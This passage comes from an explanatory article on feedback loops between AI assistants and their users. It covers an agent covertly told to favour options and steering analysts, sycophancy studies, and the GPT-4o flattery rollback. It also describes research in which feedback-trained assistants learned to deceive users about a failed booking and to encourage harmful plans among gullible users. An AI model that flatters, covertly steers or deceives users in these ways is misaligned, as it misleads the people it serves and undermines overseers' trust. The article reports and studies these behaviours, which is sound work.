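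Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. They then showed 100 participants photographs of six people of different races and sexes and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who had seen the generated images picked white men more often than they had before, but those who had seen abstract patterns did not.

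The experiments had 1,401 participants in total and gave consistent results across quite different tasks, so it is well established that people can pick up an AI system's bias in the short term. It is less certain how far this extends to judgements people care about, because participants had little at stake in a half-second look at some faces. The bias grew over 300 trials, but that doesn't show it would last through a week without using the model. The experiment also leaves out the final step of the loop, because the last group's answers did not train another model.

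### Experts and a coin flip

People with years of training might be harder to influence than volunteers looking at faces. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested this in a randomised trial, announced in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) and described in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The researchers recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes and effects from data, and gave each an AI agent that could write code and run the analysis.

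The task concerned an imaginary farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of its members had signed up for a farm advice service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or close it. It would be worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare, or as yield per unit of operating cost
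- look at how farms changed after signing up, or compare them directly with other farms and adjust for differences
- estimate the effect on the farms that signed up, or on all members
- count every farm equally, or give large farms more weight

A competent analyst could defend either option each time. But each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an article on the trial by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

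For each choice, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and told the agent in a hidden instruction. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts didn't know the agent had been given a side, and none of them guessed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

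The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60 per cent of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Analysts with more experience, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably less influenced.

In 77 per cent of decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so there was no opinion to overturn. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal they encounter, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. A reviewer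 checking the finished work for mistakes would find nothing wrong with the choice, because both options were reasonable.

The researchers also randomised which final recommendation the agent favoured. This had a weaker effect, shifting recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be chance in a trial of this size. But the agent's influence on the four earlier choices carried through to the final recommendation. The researchers could correctly predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the sides the agent had taken on those choices alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, an analyst who lets an agent settle the earlier steps has less control over the final decision than she thinks, even if she makes it herself.

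When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These figures don't quite prove that the analysts were unaware of being influenced, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it and leave out where they heard them. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent had persuaded them or they had just gone along with it.

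Experts also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices swayed their valuations as much as they swayed students'. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

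The analysts also seem to have benefited a lot from the agent. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. But this comparison is much weaker than the one based on the coin flip, because the group without AI consisted of the 11 analysts, out of 61 recruited, who chose not to use it. The difference between six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50 is too large to attribute to chance, but analysts who turn down AI may differ from the others in skill, habits or how much effort they wanted to make. The agent probably did reduce errors, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

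The 86 per cent figure is solid evidence about an agent instructed to take a side. An ordinary agent might describe both options more evenly and have less influence. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The trial used only one task, with invented data, and the researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. Because each analyst did the task once, the trial doesn't show whether an analyst whom the agent persuaded to weight large farms more heavily would do so again on her next project.

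### Ratings that do not hold still

If experts' judgements shift, the standard that builders use to decide whether an AI system has improved shifts too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one from a recently published paper in their own field. The published idea was the same in both rounds, and the researchers didn't know they would see it again.

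On average, people scored the published idea 0.44 points higher out of 10 the second time, perhaps because they had just read several mediocre AI-generated ones. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 1.01, so there may have been no general change. Individuals were inconsistent, with some ratings rising and others falling. Their consistency was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement between a person's two ratings. A person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

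"Drift" is therefore a strong word for what Zhang and colleagues found. It suggests that participants' standards moved in some direction, but the results also fit ratings that fluctuate around a fixed opinion. Participants' priorities seem to have been steady, since the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change. The study also can't show whether AI caused any of the changes in ratings, because every participant read AI-generated ideas and there was no comparison group.

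The study is more useful as a warning to builders. Between the rounds, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to pick the AI-generated ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the published idea's score also rose, even though its text was unchanged. After the team subtracted each person's change on that idea, the gain of 0.29 became a loss of 0.16, which is small enough to be due to chance.

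Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the improvement was not real. A correction based on one idea per person is noisy, and the corrected figure's margin of error still includes a gain of 0.29. But they do establish that the raw scores couldn't show whether the improvement was real. A team that had not repeated an idea would have reported an improvement without knowing whether the ideas or the raters had changed.

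### Shared words and shared answers

People may also pick up an AI system's way of talking. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good" and "let me check and get back to you", increasingly turn up in daily conversation. This claim is hard to test with such phrases because people said both long before chatbots existed, and the software learned them from people. Counting how often people say them now doesn't show whether they picked them up from a chatbot or a colleague. A word that chatbots overuse and people used to avoid would be a better test, especially if its use rose first among the heaviest chatbot users.

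A new opinion matters more than a new stock phrase, so the more serious worry is that people who consult the same system will come to the same conclusions. The Anthropic trial gives some reason to expect this. The researchers also ran the agent without telling it which side to take, and according to KIberblick it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The coin flips in the trial spread the analysts across different options, but in ordinary use the agent would presumably push nearly everyone the same way.

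Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four choices about the farms. Any two of them would then agree on all four only one time in sixteen. If both used an agent with the same preferences, and each followed it 86 per cent of the time, they would agree on any one choice about 76 per cent of the time and on all four about a third of the time. This calculation treats the choices as independent and assumes that the agent argues as hard as it did in the trial, so a real office might see less agreement. A board that commissioned two analyses might then take their agreement as confirmation, even though both analysts had used the same agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

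In the board game Go, by contrast, AI seems to have broadened how people play. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025), an overview of research on how AI and people behave, describes the second game that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move went against centuries of conventional wisdom, and AlphaGo won the game. Human players have since studied how AI plays, which has led them to many new strategies.

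Differences between Go and office work may explain this. A Go program is built to win, so it can find strong moves that people never play, and a player who copies one soon learns whether it works. An assistant trained on people's writing and raters' approval is more likely to give a familiar answer, and nobody at the cooperative will find out whether yield per hectare was the right measure. This explanation is speculative, though, and the Go example is a historical observation with no comparison group. AI can make people's ideas more alike or more varied, and researchers haven't established which effect is larger overall.

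### Attachment and dependence

Some people use chatbots more for company or comfort than for work, and the worry there is about the relationship they form with the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the risk comes from how the chatbot's tendencies and the user's interact, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. For example, a man who suspects that his neighbours are talking about him might mention it to a chatbot, which replies that his feelings make sense. He returns more certain and states the suspicion more strongly, and the chatbot responds sympathetically to the stronger version. He begins to feel that it understands him better than his sister does, so he calls her less, even though she was the person most likely to tell him he was wrong.

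Dohnány and colleagues argue that, in extreme cases, this process can trigger and sustain symptoms of psychiatric illness. They propose a mechanism but do not measure how often the process occurs, or how many of the people affected would have become ill anyway.

There is better evidence for one part of the mechanism, the effect of sycophancy. Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to say what pleases the user over what is accurate or warranted. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of chatbots and mental health, summarises a 2026 Science study by Cheng and colleagues. They found that sycophantic replies are common across leading models and can make people less inclined to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it. The replies also made people trust, prefer and depend on the AI more.

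A person may therefore like an assistant more for advice that leaves her quarrel unresolved, which is a problem for any builder that treats users' approval as a sign of quality. However, the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to "prosocial intentions", and intentions predict behaviour only roughly, just as opinions were a poor predictor of signatures in the petition experiments, so someone who feels less like apologising after talking to a chatbot may well apologise the next morning.

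Real conversations give some idea of how common the serious cases are. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude in what it describes as the first large-scale analysis of "disempowering" conversations, in which an assistant makes people less able to form accurate beliefs, judge by their own values or act on them. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. At those rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 cases of the first kind and 1,700 of the second daily.

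Nothing in this analysis was randomised. A transcript can show a chatbot endorsing a delusion, but not whether the person would have held it as firmly without the chatbot, or whether they still believed it a week later. Experiments, however, can miss rare harms that these records capture. If one conversation in 1,300 goes badly wrong, a trial with a thousand conversations will probably include one such case or none, and its average result could look reassuring. The evidence that flattery affects what people intend in the short term is fairly strong, but showing that it leads to isolation or illness would require evidence about vulnerable people over months.

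### Weaker checking and lost skill

The analysts in the Anthropic trial had passed a test of their knowledge before they started. People who know less about a task may benefit less from an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science. They all took a major American company's hiring assessment with the same AI agent and explained their thinking as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less.

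The participants chose how much to delegate, so delegation may not have caused the bad solutions. Those who delegated most may have been the ones who would have struggled anyway. With 20 people, the result is only a plausible hypothesis, but it fits with the low rate of serious flaws in the Anthropic trial if an agent mostly helps people who could tell when it had gone wrong.

But expertise doesn't always protect people. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. A likely reason is that they looked less carefully at areas it had left unmarked. Six readers is a very small group, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a tool that helps the average user helps everyone.

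Neither study shows that people lost a skill. The radiology software made the best readers worse while they were using it, but their ability to read without it may not have changed. A person who can't check an agent's statistics may never have been able to. To find a loss of skill, researchers have to measure what people can do alone, let some of them work with AI for a while, and then take it away and measure again.

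The dot experiment comes closer to such a test, because people gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's, and those estimates improved when the algorithm was accurate. But they had to make an attempt on every trial, while someone who hands a whole task to an agent makes none. Whether AI teaches a skill or weakens it may depend largely on whether people have to try first. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some staff to draft their own answer before consulting the agent and letting the rest delegate freely, then, after three months, having everyone work without it for a day.

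## What do AI assistants learn from their users' reactions?

An assistant's effect on people can influence the next model only if builders collect data on what people do afterwards. Users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies shown side by side. They can also keep coming back, which the company sees in its usage figures.

Builders usually turn choices into a training signal with a reward model, a second model that scores each reply. If reply A scores *r_A* and reply B scores *r_B*, the reward model estimates the probability that a person would choose A as 1/(1 + e^−(*r_A* − *r_B*)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when A scores one point higher. The builders adjust the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, then train the assistant to write replies that score highly.

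The scores measure approval, which people can give for different reasons. Suppose Tom asks an assistant to check his business plan for a café, and he has forgotten the second year's rent. The assistant can point out the mistake, call the plan brilliant, or convince him that nobody plans rent that far ahead. Tom may give any of these replies a thumbs-up, and the log looks the same each time. Only the first reply helps him, and the third is a form of steering because it gets a good rating by changing what he believes.

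### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when builders train an assistant directly on such ratings. Experiments on real users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so language models simulated the users and rated the assistant's replies. The researchers trained the assistant on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

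Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they badly wanted to take drugs or steal, the assistant learned to encourage them. On political questions, it learned to agree with any opinion, however extreme. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting is unrealistic.

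They then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy-style conversations easy to exploit. Each user came with a short description, which for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98 per cent responded better to sound advice. The assistant learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the first group's harmful plans and giving everyone else sound advice. Nobody designed it to do this. It learned to because treating the groups differently earns more approval than giving everybody the same advice, good or bad.

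Harm of this kind hardly affects average scores. This assistant scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, probably because the test questions seldom contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the assistant's scores on the standard tests. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often worked. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about the failed booking but more often nudged people into not booking at all, which is harder to catch. When the researchers let an assistant trained this way reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified its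 harmful advice as good for the user.

The number of real people who would reward such behaviour is unknown. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority is enough, which is fair as a point about the mechanism. But real ratings are probably noisier than simulated ones, and noise could make it harder for an assistant to find such a small group.

### The GPT-4o update

About five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released and then withdrew a model it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

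OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

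OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked useful in isolation, combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected that the assistant's memory of past conversations increased sycophancy in some cases.

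The checks before release didn't catch the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the results of its other automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction. OpenAI's A/B tests measure things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company was therefore using people's approval to check a model trained partly on approval, so an error in the training measurement was likely to recur in the test.

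This is a rare public case of user ratings helping to make a deployed assistant worse, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the ratings' effect. Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause, the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and pointed to differences that could have produced the flattery. The magazine also quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who found it concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy.

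### Why flattery earns good ratings

People say they want the truth from AI, but they don't always reward it. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 398 people either discussed a policy question or got feedback on an email they had written, using one of four versions of the same OpenAI model that differed only in their instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic one.

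The participants nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Extra flattery did not detectably improve ratings over the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Training on ratings like these would make a model less frank, but not necessarily ever more flattering. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were. With about 50 people per version in each study, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

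Flattery seems to matter more when people ask about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the Science study mentioned earlier, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

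In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. The letters were written for the experiment, but they are closer to a real apology than a rating is.

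Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues thought the sycophantic replies were better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again, so training on ratings or return visits would reward such replies. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison because people tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the sobering effect of criticism.

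In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. People in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters with their assigned chatbot every other day. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. In a separate study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one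 more often praised its objectivity.

Return visits are also an ambiguous signal because growing use may reflect familiarity as much as good advice. In the experiments reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves with each session, whichever version they used. The study can't show whether closeness leads to disclosure or the reverse, but the extra disclosure gives an assistant more to tailor its replies to.

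### How a conversation can spiral

In the GPT-4o case, the feedback loop ran through OpenAI's training. A much faster loop can form within a single conversation when a user and a chatbot amplify each other's beliefs, as Dohnány and colleagues proposed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to use a chatbot for office work, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed its advice to take more ketamine and cut off his family. The Human Line Project has collected almost 300 such cases.

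Chandra and colleagues asked whether this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she says yes or no, with the probability she currently gives that answer. The chatbot has two facts and tells her one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, so a rational listener who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds by 1.5 in whichever direction the fact points. If the misleading facts she hears ever outnumber the accurate ones by 12, she is more than 99 per cent sure of something false, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

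That happens in fewer than one in a hundred conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in half of conversations with a chatbot that always confirms the opinion she has just voiced, making up facts where necessary, because the outcome then depends entirely on which opinion she happens to voice first.

A chatbot that only tells the truth can also cause spirals, by choosing which truths to tell. If the user states the false belief, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two facts the chatbot can choose from supports it, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will pick that one. If she states the true belief, she gets a misleading fact only if both facts mislead, and the chance of that is 16 per cent. So once her confidence in the false belief passes about 71 per cent, the conversation on average increases it. If she started at 50 per cent, three misleading facts in a row would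 take her to 77 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She spirals far less often than an unsuspecting user, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that flatters her with selected true facts is more dangerous to her than one that invents facts, because heavy flattery is easier for her to spot when the facts are invented.

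The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real person can ask a doctor or a sister. The simulation therefore can't show how common spirals are. It does show that a spiral can happen without careless thinking, and that neither accuracy nor a warning is guaranteed to prevent one.

An experiment with real people found a similar result for warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less and were less interested in using it again, but they were no more willing to make amends and were about as convinced that they were right. The margins of error don't rule out a small benefit. As with the "Sponsored"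 labels in the book experiment, people could take in the warning and still follow the advice.

### Choices that people did not make

Training on people's choices assumes that the choices express something reasonably stable. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues reported that people who had picked which of two faces they found more attractive often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the photograph they had rejected, and then explained why they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

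Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page labelled the rejected reply as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why. Participants didn't object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. When shown the answer they had rejected about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant praised it as specific and accurate, although it had the facts wrong.

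This doesn't mean that 91 per cent of preference data is wrong, because real rating systems don't swap people's choices and would have recorded the original ones. Some participants also noticed more than they said. About 40 per cent showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations fitted the reply the person had originally chosen. People paid to rate text may not bother to report what looks like a glitch.

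The study undermines the idea that a person confirms a preference by going along with it. Suppose an assistant with a memory tells Tom, "Since you like blunt feedback, I'll be direct", although he never said so. Tom doesn't object and carries on with his café plan. If the company counts his silence as agreement, it records the assistant's guess as his preference. Tom may even come to have that preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people later favoured faces they had wrongly been told they chose, and shifted how they intended to vote after researchers secretly reversed their answers to political questions.

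The wording of a question can also change the data, so builders have to decide what to ask before they collect any labels. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people take personal questions to chatbots, asked users to choose between a model's original replies and those of a further-trained version. Users favoured the originals when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to consider what would help them discover things about themselves, they chose the further-trained version's replies more often, though not clearly more than half the time.

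To measure the damage bad labels do, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. With a tenth of them swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on clean test data fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse replies, which affects how strongly the assistant learns to prefer one over the other, shrank much faster. It halved when 16 per cent of labels were wrong in the smaller model and 33 per cent in the larger. Swapping labels on close calls did far more harm than swapping the same number on easy ones.

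Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels swapped, the data held no information about which replies were better, so the picks were no better than random. But the scores of the chosen replies rose with the number of candidates, just as the highest of 64 random numbers tends to beat the highest of two. A builder who watched only those scores would think the assistant was improving.

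Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected, and nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu told the models that the rejected reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

### One report counted three times

An assistant's output can also get back to AI systems without any rating, when people repeat it as if they knew it themselves. Suppose a woman posts online that her town's tap water made her ill. An assistant passes this on to two of her neighbours, who each post that the water is bad. Another assistant then searches the web and finds three residents complaining about the water, two of whom are repeating what the first assistant told them.

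Suppose that before anyone posts, the odds that the water is bad are 1 to 1, and that one honest report doubles them. The first post raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. The next two posts are from neighbours who only repeated what they had heard, so the probability should stay at 67 per cent. An assistant that treats the three posts as independent doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If it then tells more neighbours that the water is very probably bad, their posts will raise the figure again.

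Huang, Liu and colleagues trained two small language models to avoid treating repeated reports as new evidence in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (October 2026). Their artificial examples state who reported what, how reliable each source has been, and which reports merely pass on earlier ones. The usual training method gives a model the right probability for each example separately. Huang and colleagues also penalised the models for changing their estimates when a report added no new evidence, and for reacting differently to the same new evidence depending on how many repetitions came before it.

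Eight repetitions that should have changed nothing typically moved the conventionally trained models' odds by a factor of about 2.8 in one case and 3.0 in the other, more than one real report does in the tap-water example. For models trained with the new method, the factors were about 1.1. Their errors in responding to new evidence also fell by more than 40 per cent, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore everything. However, they saw nearly twice as many versions of each training example as the conventionally trained models, which may account for some of the gain.

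The researchers also simulated a loop in which a more confident model led more people to repeat its claims back to it. Over three rounds, the new method cut each type of error by an average of 65 to 91 per cent. Both the user's belief and the model's confidence grow in this loop, whereas only the user's belief changes in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

All of this depends on knowing which reports were based on which others. Huang and colleagues supplied that information, but online posts rarely include it, and people don't always disclose their sources. Most of the analysts in the Anthropic trial, for example, repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, so a reader would have thought the arguments were the analysts' own. A repeated claim can still come with new evidence. A neighbour who tested her own water before posting has added some, even if a chatbot gave her the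 idea.

### Handing decisions over

Labeling every copied claim would solve the tap-water problem, but it wouldn't fix the loop that *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes. The paper uses "delegation" to mean adopting an AI system's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or thought of one's own. If many people delegate to similar systems, their choices start to reflect those systems, and later models learn from these choices as examples of what people want.

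This differs from model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on AI-generated content lose information about the original data. Builders can reduce model collapse by filtering out AI text, keeping older data or paying people to write new text. These measures don't help if the people themselves have changed. If a man chooses a pension because an assistant told him to, he has still made a real choice, so a filter for AI text won't remove it from the records.

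Suppose 1,000 employees choose between pension funds A and B, and 600 would choose A on their own. An assistant trained on a record of those choices recommends A to everyone, and 700 employees follow it without further thought. The other 300 split as before, so 880 people now choose A. The next model also recommends A, and the number stays at 880 unless more employees follow the recommendation automatically. Now suppose opinion changes, and 60 per cent of employees would choose B if they thought about it. With 700 still following the assistant, the record shows 820 choosing A, so a builder would see a small dip in A's popularity and miss the change of majority.

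A builder who knew which employees had followed the advice could look at the other 300 and find the new majority for B. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that such an untouched group will always exist, since people who never open a chatbot still talk to colleagues who do. They are right that nobody can assume it will. But the tools and institutions around people have always influenced their choices, as they also point out with examples like print and search engines. Some influence on the 300 wouldn't make their choices useless, as long as they still responded to things the assistant had missed.

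Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that the evidence can't yet show how widespread delegation is. Most studies measure whether people use AI or are willing to, and few observe them relying on it in decisions that matter. They cite controlled studies in which AI help improved individuals' work but made different people's work more alike. They say nobody has yet studied what happens when developers train the next model on that more uniform work. Competing models, varied questions and distrust of machines could all weaken the effect.

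How much the data would degrade also depends on what the records contain. If they hold only people's choices, as with advice about a quarrel or a career, people who follow a mistaken recommendation can keep adding evidence that seems to support it. Pension funds, however, also publish their returns. If fund A does badly for ten years, a model trained on those figures can learn that it was a poor choice, no matter how many people followed the assistant's advice.

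## Why is the harm of such a system hard to measure?

Whether a system has harmed someone depends on how she would have fared without it, which nobody can observe once she has used it. Builders and their customers therefore tend to check what they can observe, such as whether the system's predictions come true. In some cases, those predictions become more accurate as the harm increases.

### A model that improves as patients die

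Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients each. Doctors treat everyone in group A, and 80 survive. In group B, 60 per cent of patients survive with treatment and 20 per cent without it. Doctors treat half of group B, so 30 treated and 10 untreated patients survive. A model trained on these records correctly estimates the survival rate at 80 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B. The treatment is scarce, so the doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects and stop treating group B. Survival in group B falls to 20 per cent.

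Medical researchers often judge such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well it ranks patients. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better chance of surviving than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Before the change, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 possible pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 4,800 pairs correctly, ties on 4,000 and gets 800 wrong, for an AUC of 0.71. After the change, 100 patients survive and 100 die. The model ranks 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 3,200, for an AUC of 0.80. Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises because the doctors' response to the model made the two groups more different.

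The general conditions for this appear in a paper by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their simplified setting, doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and the model leads them to treat only one of two groups. A rise in AUC can then mean either harm or benefit:

| What the model predicts | Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
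|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Those likely to survive | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Those likely to survive | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Heart attack | Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |

The hospital example resembles the first row, except that doctors had treated only half of group B. The third row describes a common use of risk scores. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and that giving the high-risk group a drug cuts its heart attacks from 40 to 20. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the drug works. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that had prevented 20 heart attacks.

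The model's accuracy on old records doesn't affect any of these results, so even an excellent validation study can't establish that using the model will help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic treats the patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would have benefited.

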